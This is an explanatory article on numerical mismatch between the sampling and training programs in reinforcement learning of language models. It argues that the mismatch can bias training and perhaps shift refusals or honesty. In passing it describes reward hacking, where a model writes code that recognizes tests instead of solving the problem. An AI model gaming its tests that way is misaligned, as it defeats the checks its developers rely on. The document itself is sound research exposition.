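# Numerical mismatch between the sampling and training copies of a language model, and whether it is an alignment risk

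## How one set of weights becomes two policies

Training-inference mismatch is a difference between the probabilities that two programs assign to the same text while running the same language model. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses, receives scores for them, and is adjusted to score higher. For speed, developers usually use one program to write the responses and another to compute the adjustments. Both programs load the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in theory both do the same calculation. In practice, they round intermediate results differently, so the probabilities used to compute the adjustments are not exactly the ones used to write the responses.

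Engineers have studied the effect closely since the summer of 2025, mostly because it can make training runs fail. It also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers use reinforcement learning to shape a model's conduct as well as its mathematical skill. Most measurements concern mathematics, though, so any conclusions about values or safety are inferences.

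### The training loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt and everything the model has written so far make up the prefix. From the prefix, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. The model is therefore a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Two programs that compute different probabilities for the same prefix carry out different policies, even if they share every weight.

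Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a whole response is a product of thousands of factors and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. If two programs differ by 0.01 nats on a token, one gives it about 1 percent more probability than the other. If they differ by 1 nat, one gives it about 2.7 times as much.

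The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in Lambert's textbook on this kind of training describes the basic loop. The model answers a set of prompts, something scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights in small steps. The scorer may be another model that predicts human preferences, or a simple check of whether the final answer to a math problem is right.

1. The sampler, also known as the rollout engine or inference engine, writes several responses to each prompt. These are the rollouts.
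2. The scorer gives each rollout a reward. Subtracting the average reward for that prompt yields the advantage, which is positive for a better-than-average response and negative for a worse one.
3. The trainer reads the rollouts, recomputes the probability of every token in them, and updates the weights.
4. The system copies the new weights back into the sampler.

Step 3 uses a formula known as the policy gradient. If yₜ is the token at position t, hₜ its prefix, A the advantage and p the trainer's policy, then

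update ∝ average over rollouts of Σₜ A · ∇ log p(yₜ | hₜ)

Moving the weights in the direction of ∇ log p makes the token more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that the formula gives the gradient of the expected reward only when the policy in the formula also generated the rollouts. Expected reward weights each response by how often the model would produce it, and those frequencies enter the formula only through sampling. If another policy, q, generates the rollouts, some responses appear too often and others too rarely, and this error carries over into the update. Training is called on-policy when it meets this condition and off-policy when it doesn't.

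Using a single program for everything would meet the condition, but writing responses is slow because each token can be generated only after the one before it. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher model scores every token of a student's responses. With a 7-billion-parameter student, writing and scoring took 76 percent of each training step. So developers use a program built for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, to write the responses, and a training framework, such as FSDP or Megatron, to update the weights.

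### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that says where the point goes. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a three-digit decimal format. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format stores it as 1,250, losing 3.4.

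*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two 16-bit formats in which language models commonly run. Google's BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, while the older FP16 has 5 and 10. The remaining bit holds the sign. Just above 1, BF16 values are 0.0078 apart and FP16 values are 0.00098 apart, so 1.003 rounds to exactly 1 in BF16 and to about 1.0029 in FP16. The gaps widen as numbers grow, and between 128 and 256 BF16 can hold only whole numbers. But BF16 has a much larger range, reaching about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while FP16 stops near 66,000. BF16 became the usual choice despite being coarser because it rarely overflows, which makes the first and largest stage of training much easier to manage.

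Coarse rounding can give two programs different results for the same calculation because the rounding errors depend on the order of operations. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit floating-point format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. In the first grouping, the format can hold every intermediate result exactly. In the second, 0.5 + 2 gives 2.5, which is halfway between the available values 2 and 3 and rounds to 2. Adding the other 0.5 gives 2.5 again, which again rounds to 2. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

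In 16-bit and even 64-bit formats, the order of addition can still change the sum, though the errors are smaller. In one experiment, adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each entry in each layer, and every layer works on the rounded output of the one below.

### Where the two programs diverge

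The simplest cause is a difference in precision. Many developers run the sampler in fewer bits than the trainer, a practice called quantization, to save memory and time. *AIS* (2026), a study of training with quantized samplers, describes the usual 8-bit format, FP8, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, so the next value above 1 is 1.125. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can multiply matrices up to twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes how, at each training step, the system rounds the trainer's 16-bit weights in blocks to FP8 and loads the result into the sampler, while the trainer continues with the originals. Every update is therefore rounded before it can affect what the model writes, and a change too small to push a weight over a rounding boundary can leave the sampler's copy of that weight unchanged.

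Some systems quantize only the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the sampler doesn't have to recompute them. The sampling and training copies then have identical weights, but the sampler still computes each new token from rounded results for the earlier ones. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the combined effect of such differences as a small bounded error added to every logit.

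Two programs that both nominally use BF16 can still round in different places. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trace this to kernels, the routines that carry out single operations on the chip. When one operation feeds another, separate kernels write the intermediate value to memory in BF16 and read it back. A fused kernel, which does both operations, can hold that value in 32-bit precision and round only at the end. If the intermediate value is 1.003 and the second operation subtracts 1, the fused kernel returns about 0.003, while the separate kernels round 1.003 to 1 and return 0. Ke and colleagues found such differences in three parts of the Qwen models, including the part that encodes each token's position, and later showed that aligning them can determine whether training succeeds. Increasing precision in only one program can make the mismatch worse, as it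 did for two of three models when the trainer alone kept one of these parts in 32 bits.

The sampler and the trainer can also add numbers in a different order. The sampler produces a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all positions of the finished response in parallel. As Marek and Ryabinin note, the same kernel can therefore receive inputs of different shapes in the two programs, which can change the order of addition. Splitting the model across several chips similarly affects the order.

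Batch size, the number of requests a program handles at once, also changes the order of additions. A small batch leaves processors idle, so an efficient kernel splits each sum among several of them, while a larger batch makes that split unnecessary. A user's request therefore gets slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed variable outputs on parallel processors finishing in unpredictable order. But according to He, the computation of a language model's outputs normally contains no step where this matters, and repeating the same matrix product on the same batch gives identical bits every time.

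He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. He set the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower. A test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds with the better of his two versions, compared with 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM.

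Without batch-invariant kernels, the sampler's numerical results vary from one moment to the next, so it is closer to a family of nearly identical policies than to a single policy. Differences in hardware add more variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, again with the program always taking the top token. Accuracy and answer length both varied across the combinations, but much less in FP16 than in BF16.

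Mixture-of-experts models add an abrupt error to the gradual ones described so far. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last of those spots, an error in the fourth decimal can change which one is selected, and the token then passes through a different set of weights. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of one such model, identifies the router as the main source of disagreement between sampler and trainer, with BF16 rounding also contributing.

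*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit that account. It compares the logits that the two programs computed for the same prefixes. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences clustered near zero and stayed within the bounds expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were just as small, but there was also a long tail of large ones. The tail was heavier for tokens where the programs had picked different experts in more layers.

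A few causes of the mismatch are bookkeeping errors unrelated to rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several. A sampler may draw only from the most probable tokens yet report probabilities for the full vocabulary. Converting a response to text and back can break it into different tokens. Engineers can remove these causes by configuring the system properly, but they cannot do the same for quantization or for the use of two codebases built for different jobs.

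### How large the gap is

For each token that the sampler wrote, the per-token gap is the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's:

δₜ = log p(yₜ | hₜ) − log q(yₜ | hₜ)

A gap of zero means the two copies give that token the same probability. Raising e to the power of the gap gives the importance ratio, which is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Many proposed corrections use this ratio.

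Yu, Wang and colleagues summarize a whole training run with a number they call the mismatch level. They reverse the sign of the gap, making it sampler minus trainer, and average it over all sampled tokens and then over the steps of the run. The mismatch level estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from sampler to trainer, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. It was 0.0008 nats per token for their unmodified vLLM sampler in BF16. Other groups report figures of the same order with other models and training frameworks.

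| Measurement | Sampler format | Average gap, sampler minus trainer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Wang and colleagues, distillation | BF16 | 0.0008 |
| Ke and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | BF16 | 0.00065 |
| Ke and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | BF16 | 0.00074 |
| Ke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | BF16 | 0.00038 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | BF16 | below 0.001 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | FP8 | about 0.02 |

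These averages understate the size of a typical gap because positive and negative gaps largely cancel. The remainder is roughly half the mean squared gap, at least when the gaps are small. An average of 0.0008 therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.04 nats in either direction, which is about fifty times the average and amounts to a 4 percent difference in probability.

The gap for a single token can be much larger than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) plots the mean and the largest gap in each batch while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trains. The mean stays small, but some tokens have gaps near 1, meaning that one program gives the token almost three times the probability that the other does.

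In the same study, Qwen3-8B, running in BF16, answered a competition problem with a sentence that began "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler took its most probable token at each step, and the trainer's probabilities were nearly the same for most of the sentence. After "states", however, the trainer's most probable token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a log-probability of −0.577, or about 56 percent. That leaves at most 44 percent for "that", the sampler's top token. Taking the trainer's most probable token instead would have produced "The problem states:", and the response would have continued from a different prefix.

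The mismatch also grows with length, because log-probabilities add along a response. At 0.0008 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens accumulates an average difference of 8 nats, so a typical response of that length is about 3,000 (e⁸) times less probable under the trainer than under the sampler that generated it. This difference is small relative to the response's total log-probability under either program. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the total would be about −1,050 nats, and 8 nats is less than 1 percent of that. Still, a method that compares the two programs on entire responses has to work with ratios in the thousands, while the ratios for individual tokens are mostly near 1.

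Qi and colleagues observed this accumulation directly by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer competition problems and computing the probability of each complete response in the trainer. In BF16, the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities grew with response length, and in FP16 it was about 24 times smaller. With an FP8 sampler, Li and colleagues measured a gap of 8.9 nats on long responses. A gap of 0.02 nats per token adds up to that total after about 450 tokens.

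All of these figures apply when both programs hold the same weights, which is often not the case. To keep expensive chips busy, many systems let the sampler keep generating while the trainer computes the next update, so rollouts come from weights one or more versions old. Marek and Ryabinin note that the delay is worst in tasks such as agentic coding, where some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours or days. The mismatch that comes from old weights is called staleness, and the mismatch that remains when the weights are identical is the numerical discrepancy.

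Li and colleagues separate the two exactly by computing one more log-probability, using the sampler's old weights in the trainer's arithmetic. If p_old stands for that policy, then

δₜ = [log p(yₜ | hₜ) − log p_old(yₜ | hₜ)] + [log p_old(yₜ | hₜ) − log q(yₜ | hₜ)]

The first bracket measures staleness, because only the weights differ, and the second measures the numerical discrepancy, because only the arithmetic differs. The middle term can be hard to get in practice. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) describes systems in which the old weights are no longer available when the trainer needs them.

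Staleness and numerical discrepancy behave differently over time. In Li and colleagues' runs of 40 training steps, the numerical discrepancy of the FP8 sampler stayed near 0.02 nats per token. The staleness of a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights started near zero and grew by two orders of magnitude as the trainer's weights changed. Copying the current weights into the sampler removes staleness but leaves the numerical discrepancy unchanged. A finished model has no newer version to lag behind, so any difference between the model the trainer computed and the model people use is numerical. The numerical discrepancy is smaller and steadier than staleness, but it is the part that remains relevant to alignment after training.

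### Which copy acts

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought the problem to general notice in a report posted online on August 5, 2025. They loaded the weights of the dense model Qwen2.5-32B into both vLLM and FSDP and compared the probabilities token by token. Many differed significantly, and certain tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. Yao and colleagues concluded that training people assumed was on-policy had actually been off-policy, and they proposed a correction called truncated importance sampling. Several widely used training frameworks adopted it within three weeks. A later conference version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, extends the work to 8-bit samplers.

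*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large model that the Chinese company MiniMax released that June, describes a training run in which the reward would not rise. The developers plotted each token's probability in training mode against its probability in inference mode and found a correlation of roughly 0.9, where it should have been 1. They checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32 bits raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise. They had not seen the problem in smaller dense models, so it could have seemed specific to their unusual architecture. Yao and colleagues later showed that a conventional model in standard software had it too.

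Both reports treat the mismatch as an obstacle to raising rewards, but it also affects which version of the model acts. During training, the sampler generates the responses that earn rewards and, in agent training, run commands and edit files. The trainer generates no text, but it uses its own probabilities to compute each update. After release, a third program usually generates the responses, with its own kernels, perhaps its own quantization, and a batch size that varies with traffic. The acting copy, meaning whichever numerical version produces outputs that have effects, is therefore never the trainer's version.

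Qi and colleagues point out that the weights that perform best in the trainer's arithmetic need not perform best in the arithmetic used to serve users. Extending this point to refusals or honesty is an inference, and it depends on how often an important decision comes down to a near tie. In the Qwen3-8B example, the rival tokens were "that" and a colon, and either would have been harmless. But if a model were almost equally likely to refuse a dangerous request or comply with it, an error of the same size could change which it does. A developer's claim that a model is aligned therefore depends on which copy the training aligned and whether that copy is close enough to the one that acts.

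## The case that mismatch changes what training optimizes

Random rounding errors would make each update slightly noisier, but they would do little harm to training because they would largely cancel over thousands of updates. An error that pushes the same way every time is more worrying, because its effects add up and training ends up optimizing something other than the reward. Marek and Ryabinin argue that the mismatch causes this second kind of error. They split the expected update into two parts, only one of which depends on which tokens earned the reward.

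### Drift and signal

Take a single prefix, and let v be any token that could come next. The trainer gives it probability p(v) and the sampler gives it q(v). In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies a quantity that statisticians call the score, which has nothing to do with the grade a response receives:

s(v) = ∇ log p(v)

Since ∇ log p(v) equals ∇p(v) / p(v), the average score under the trainer's own probabilities is always zero:

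Σᵥ p(v) · s(v) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever some tokens gain, others must lose.

For this reason, on-policy training does nothing on average when every response earns the same reward. Each update makes the sampled token more likely, but common tokens get many small pushes and rare tokens get a few large ones, and the two balance. Mismatch upsets the balance. The tokens now arrive with the sampler's frequencies, while the size of each push still comes from the trainer's probabilities. The average score becomes

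s̄ = Σᵥ q(v) · s(v)

which is generally not zero.

To handle rewards that vary, Marek and Ryabinin use a standard identity: the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Let R be the reward that the finished response earns, and let E_q be the average over everything the sampler might write from this prefix. Then

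E_q[R · s] = E_q[R] · s̄ + Cov_q(R, s)

The drift is E_q[R] · s̄, and the signal is Cov_q(R, s). The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards, which is what training is supposed to pick up. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average. If the two copies agree, s̄ is zero, so the drift is zero whatever the rewards are.

Li and colleagues write s̄ as −∇KL(q‖p), so a step along s̄ reduces the KL divergence from sampler to trainer. The drift therefore pulls the trainer toward the sampler when the average reward is positive and pushes it away when the average is negative. Marek and Ryabinin compare the pull to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the student is the trainer, and the teacher is the sampler, a slightly distorted copy of the trainer.

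### A choice between two tokens

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "so" and "thus", and the choice between them doesn't affect the answer. A single logit controls the choice. The trainer gives "so" a probability of 0.60, the sampler gives it 0.58, and every response gets a reward of +1. The score is the derivative of the trainer's log-probability with respect to the logit, which is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for "so" and −0.60 for "thus".

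If the trainer wrote its own rollouts, the expected update would be

0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × (−0.60) = 0

With rollouts from the sampler, it is

0.58 × 0.40 + 0.42 × (−0.60) = −0.02

The update makes "so" less likely, although both words earn the same reward. Drawing tokens from the sampler has the same average effect as drawing them from the trainer and multiplying each reward by q/p. That multiplier is 0.58/0.60, or about 0.97, for "so" and 0.42/0.40, or 1.05, for "thus", which means the model is trained as if "thus" had earned the higher reward.

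Training then copies the new weights into the sampler. The trainer's logit started at 0.405 and the sampler's at 0.323, so the sampler's arithmetic lowers the logit by about 0.083. Suppose it lowers the logit by the same amount after every copy. At a learning rate of 1, the first update lowers the trainer's probability of "so" from 0.60 to 0.595. After the copy, the sampler's probability is 0.575, so the gap is 0.02 again, and the next step lowers both probabilities further. The trainer's probability falls to 0.50 after about 20 steps and to about 0.20 after 100.

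The gap in this example has a KL divergence of about 0.0008 nats, which matches the mismatch that Yu, Wang and colleagues measured for an ordinary BF16 sampler. The example moves faster than real training, which changes any one logit much less per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the fall to 0.50 would take about 2,000 steps.

The more important simplification is that the offset always has the same sign. If the sign were random at each step, the logit would take a random walk. After 20 steps it would typically have moved by 0.09 instead of 0.41, leaving the probability of "so" between about 0.58 and 0.62. The case for a systematic pressure depends largely on whether the sign in real training is closer to constant or to random.

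### Why centering the rewards does not remove drift

Most developers train on advantages instead of raw rewards. This is called group centering, because the advantages of all responses to a prompt add up to zero. In the two-token example, every response earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the drift disappears.

On real tasks some responses succeed and others fail, and drift arises separately at each prefix. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, with an advantage of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. After a sound first step, its chance of success is 80 percent, so the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. After a mistaken first step, the chance is 20 percent and the average is −0.6. The overall average is zero, as intended. But if the choice between "so" and "thus" comes after the sound step, the drift is 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.012, and if it comes after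 the mistaken step, the drift is +0.012. The two drifts cancel only if the offset is the same in both places and both updates affect the same weights in the same way.

Marek and Ryabinin conclude that drift occurs at exactly the prefixes that carry learning signal. It pulls the trainer toward the sampler when a response is going well and pushes it away when a response is going badly, even on tokens that don't affect the outcome. Group centering reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it.

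Response length is another reason the cancellation is incomplete. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note that many systems weight every token equally, so a long response counts for more than a short one. If a right answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 300 tokens has −1, the average advantage per token is (100 − 300) / 400 = −0.5. Long responses fail more often, so the net push is usually away from the sampler.

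Wang and colleagues also work out how this push affects entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over tokens. They study samplers that draw only from the most probable tokens, while the trainer computes probabilities for the full vocabulary. Such a sampler is sharper than the trainer, meaning it favors the likely tokens more strongly. They prove that, to a first approximation, a constant positive advantage then lowers the trainer's entropy and a constant negative one raises it. Both effects reverse when the sampler is flatter than the trainer.

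Their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model confirmed the prediction. The experiments compared two common ways of treating responses that exceed the length limit. Counting these responses as failures made the average advantage negative, and entropy rose. Leaving them out of the update made the average advantage positive, and entropy fell. When the sampler drew from the full vocabulary, the two rules gave indistinguishable results. The mismatch came from a sampling setting, so the study is not evidence about rounding. But it does show that mismatch can push a general property of a model's writing in a predictable direction that the reward did not specify.

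### A teacher that moves with the student

Drift alone doesn't explain why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to mismatch. Developers routinely fine-tune a model on text written by people or by a different model, with no correction, and training remains stable even though the mismatch is far larger than any rounding error.

Marek and Ryabinin looked for the difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning by first noting how similar they are. If a correct response earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the sampler is never updated, the policy gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses. Reinforcement learning usually differs from this because some rewards are negative and the sampler receives new weights during training.

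They tested both differences with Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They created a controlled mismatch by slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. In offline runs the sampler kept its initial weights, and in online runs it received a perturbed copy of the trainer's weights after every step.

| Reward for correct / incorrect | Offline | Online |
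|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | stable | least stable |
| 0 / −1 | unstable | intermediate |
| group-centered | unstable | most stable |

The only scheme that worked offline was the worst one online, so different mechanisms must operate in the two settings. The problem offline is negative rewards. If the sampler stays at 0.58 and every reward is −1, the trainer at 0.60 moves away from it, which widens the gap and makes the next push larger. Nothing stops this, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. Online training is largely protected because a very unlikely token seldom appears in a rollout and so receives few further pushes.

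In online training, the problem comes from combining positive rewards with a sampler that follows the trainer. For the two-token example with a constant reward of +1, the table gives the trainer's probability of "so" when the sampler receives new weights after every step and when the sampler stays fixed.

| Step | Sampler follows the trainer, logit offset −0.083 | Sampler fixed at 0.58 | Sampler fixed at 0.10 |
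|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

A fixed teacher can change the student a lot, as the last column shows, but the student stops moving once it matches the teacher. If the teacher is always slightly below the student, the student never matches it, because each time the trainer approaches the sampler, copying the weights moves the sampler away by the same amount. On this account, stability depends on whether the teacher stays still.

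The account also fits the order of the online results. As the model improves, the average reward rises if rewards are 1 and 0, so the drift gets stronger. If rewards are 0 and −1, the average moves toward zero. Group centering keeps the average at zero for each prompt.

Two other findings support the idea that drift accumulates. In a related test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Marek and Ryabinin added perturbations of three sizes to the sampler. One existing training method collapsed after about 160 steps with the smallest perturbation, 80 with the middle one and 20 with the largest. When they subtracted s̄ from every score, which cancels the drift and leaves the signal, training remained stable under the largest perturbation. But when Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) repeated that test in *Sampler Replay*, the corrected run stalled and became very noisy, so drift may not be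 the whole explanation.

Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe because mild mismatch produced no clear differences in runs within their compute budget. They treat these short runs as a stand-in for long training with small errors. Their 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps with an FP8 sampler and no correction, so the extrapolation to ordinary conditions is still a hypothesis.

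Li and colleagues attribute the self-strengthening feedback loop to staleness, where each update widens the gap that distorts the next one. The numerical discrepancy, however, stays steady, so it biases each update by roughly the same amount. The two-token example behaves like the numerical case, with a push of about 0.02 at each of the first 20 steps and a total that grows because the pushes point the same way.

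A steady bias can still lead to a different model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with an FP8 sampler and no correction. At step 20, the KL divergence between this model and one trained on-policy was 1.6 times the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. At step 40, it was 12.7 times. The uncorrected model solved 26 percent of the test problems, compared with 46.5 percent for the on-policy model.

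### Objective-level hacking

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the training objective, the quantity that the updates are meant to increase. They wanted to explain why the mismatch grows during training in mixture-of-experts models even though the two programs synchronize their weights at every step. They reason that the mismatch should stay roughly level if rounding errors were only momentary noise, so its growth suggests that something in the objective moves the weights toward values where the programs disagree more.

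They show that training on the sampler's rollouts is approximately equivalent to maximizing the intended objective plus an extra term:

extra term ≈ Σ Cov_p(X, q/p)

The sum is over tokens. X is a token's contribution to the intended objective, which is its advantage multiplied by how much the update has changed its probability, adjusted for the number and length of the responses. The ratio q/p is the multiplier that made "thus" look better than "so". In successful responses, the extra term favors tokens that the sampler overrates, and in unsuccessful ones it penalizes them. With a constant reward, the gradient of the extra term at a prefix is exactly Marek and Ryabinin's drift, which is −0.02 in the example.

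Dong and colleagues call the pursuit of this term "objective-level hacking". They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on competition mathematics, and measured the mismatch at each step as the standard deviation of p/q over all sampled tokens. Correcting for the ratio slowed the growth of the mismatch, which suggests that the bias contributes to it. But the mismatch still grew, so they looked for other sources of bias.

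To keep updates small, many training methods use clipping, which ignores a token once its probability has changed by more than a set amount. Stricter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, even though it affected fewer than 0.4 percent of tokens. Dong and colleagues argue that clipping also distorts how much weight different tokens receive, and so adds its own unintended term to the objective. The mismatch did not grow in the same way under a method that clips whole responses.

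They used this more stable method to test cause and effect. Leaving everything else unchanged, they multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow in all three cases, faster with larger multipliers, and accuracy fell and did not recover. Setting the weight of these tokens to zero had a similar effect. When they instead multiplied each token's weight by a random number with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a change about as large as the 1.2 multiplier, the mismatch did not grow abnormally.

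This is the most direct evidence that bias matters more than noise, but the bias was artificial. The stable baseline used two different programs, so it already contained ordinary numerical error, yet its mismatch did not grow abnormally. In this setup, rounding alone was apparently not enough to start the process.

Once the mismatch starts to grow, the growth can sustain itself. An unlikely token tends to appear in a rollout when the sampler assigns it too high a probability, so p/q is too low on average for the unlikely tokens that are sampled. A larger mismatch strengthens this selection effect, which biases the updates more and increases the mismatch further. Dong and colleagues report that going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data often failed to prevent the eventual collapse.

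The growth depends heavily on the kind of model. Over the same number of updates, the mismatch nearly doubled in the mixture-of-experts model, from 0.0142 to 0.0266, but barely changed in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. This helps reconcile the results with those of Li and colleagues, who found a steady numerical discrepancy in small dense models.

The name "objective-level hacking" refers to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. In both cases, the training signal contains a component that the developers didn't intend, and optimization follows it because it is consistent. Dong and colleagues tracked an estimate of this component in a run with doubled weights for unlikely tokens. It grew during training, as one would expect if training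 were optimizing for it. They saw no such growth in the undistorted baseline. They did not track the corresponding component for rounding error.

Mismatch otherwise differs from reward hacking. A model that hacks its reward gets better scores through behavior that people can recognize as cheating. With mismatch, the scorer works correctly, the model's accuracy falls as the mismatch grows, and no particular response contains an exploit. The unintended objective describes where the updates lead on average. The resemblance that matters for alignment is that a well-designed reward does not prevent the problem.

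### From drift to behavior

None of these experiments measured honesty or refusals. The argument that mismatch could affect them starts from the fact that drift does not depend on what the reward is for. When two ways of responding earn the same reward, the reward does not keep the model from drifting toward one of them, and even a weak bias in training can cause that drift if it persists.

The push in the two-token example is weak. If choosing "so" raised the reward from 1 to about 1.09, the drift would not begin. Mismatch of ordinary size is therefore unlikely to outweigh a reward that clearly favors one behavior. It matters more for behavior that the reward ignores. Training on mathematics, for example, checks the final answer and usually gives no direct reward for admitting uncertainty or for declining to help with something dangerous.

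Researchers already know that training can change behavior the reward does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread because it happens to accompany high rewards. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. Their measure of sycophancy was the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. They predicted its change from an equation first used in evolutionary biology:

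change in trait = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a response. The predictions closely followed the measured changes.

This equation holds whatever causes the probabilities to change, so it also applies to drift. Hitchhiking requires a trait that is correlated with reward, so it cannot happen when the reward is constant. Drift would still change the probabilities, and a trait would spread if it were more common in responses that the sampler gives a higher probability than the training copy does. Because of this covariance, the alignment argument mainly requires the numerical offset to point in a consistent direction that is related to behavior people care about.

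There is some evidence that the errors are consistent, though little of it concerns full-precision samplers. *QUADS* (2026) compares the internal values that a BF16 trainer and a BF16 sampler compute from the same input. The differences are concentrated in certain channels (fixed positions in the model's internal representation). Because the comparison uses absolute differences, it shows where the programs disagree but not whether they disagree in the same direction each time. Dong and colleagues found in a simulation that BF16 rounding pushes small probabilities onto the same few values regardless of the random seed, which at least suggests that the errors have a regular structure.

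Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, show that rounding errors can accumulate during training. They studied a GPT-2 model whose training repeatedly broke down after several thousand steps in BF16, and traced the failure to one calculation in its second layer. Rounding to the nearest value is unbiased for random numbers, but the numbers in this calculation followed a pattern that biased the errors in one direction. The errors also affected similar combinations of weights at every step, so they added up. A small change that removed the rounding bias made training stable. This result refutes the general assumption that rounding errors must average out, but it comes from ordinary pretraining in a single program, so it doesn't show that the difference between a sampler and a trainer behaves the same way.

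Quantization seems more likely to produce a consistent offset. According to *ReQAT* (2026), 4-bit quantization tends to flatten the distribution by lowering the probability of the most likely token and raising the alternatives. If a 4-bit sampler did this throughout training, Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a positive average advantage would gradually flatten the trainer's distribution too. The offset may be systematic, but its direction varies with context. *ReSET* (2026) finds that quantization flattens the distribution where the model is confident but can sharpen it where the model is very uncertain and in the middle of a difficult step. Sharpening is more frequent at certain tokens, including "Alternatively", which often introduces a change of approach.

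Other sources of error are less regular. The part of the offset that varies with batch size should behave more like the random walk. The numerical discrepancy in Li and colleagues' runs stayed steady in size, but its direction could still have changed.

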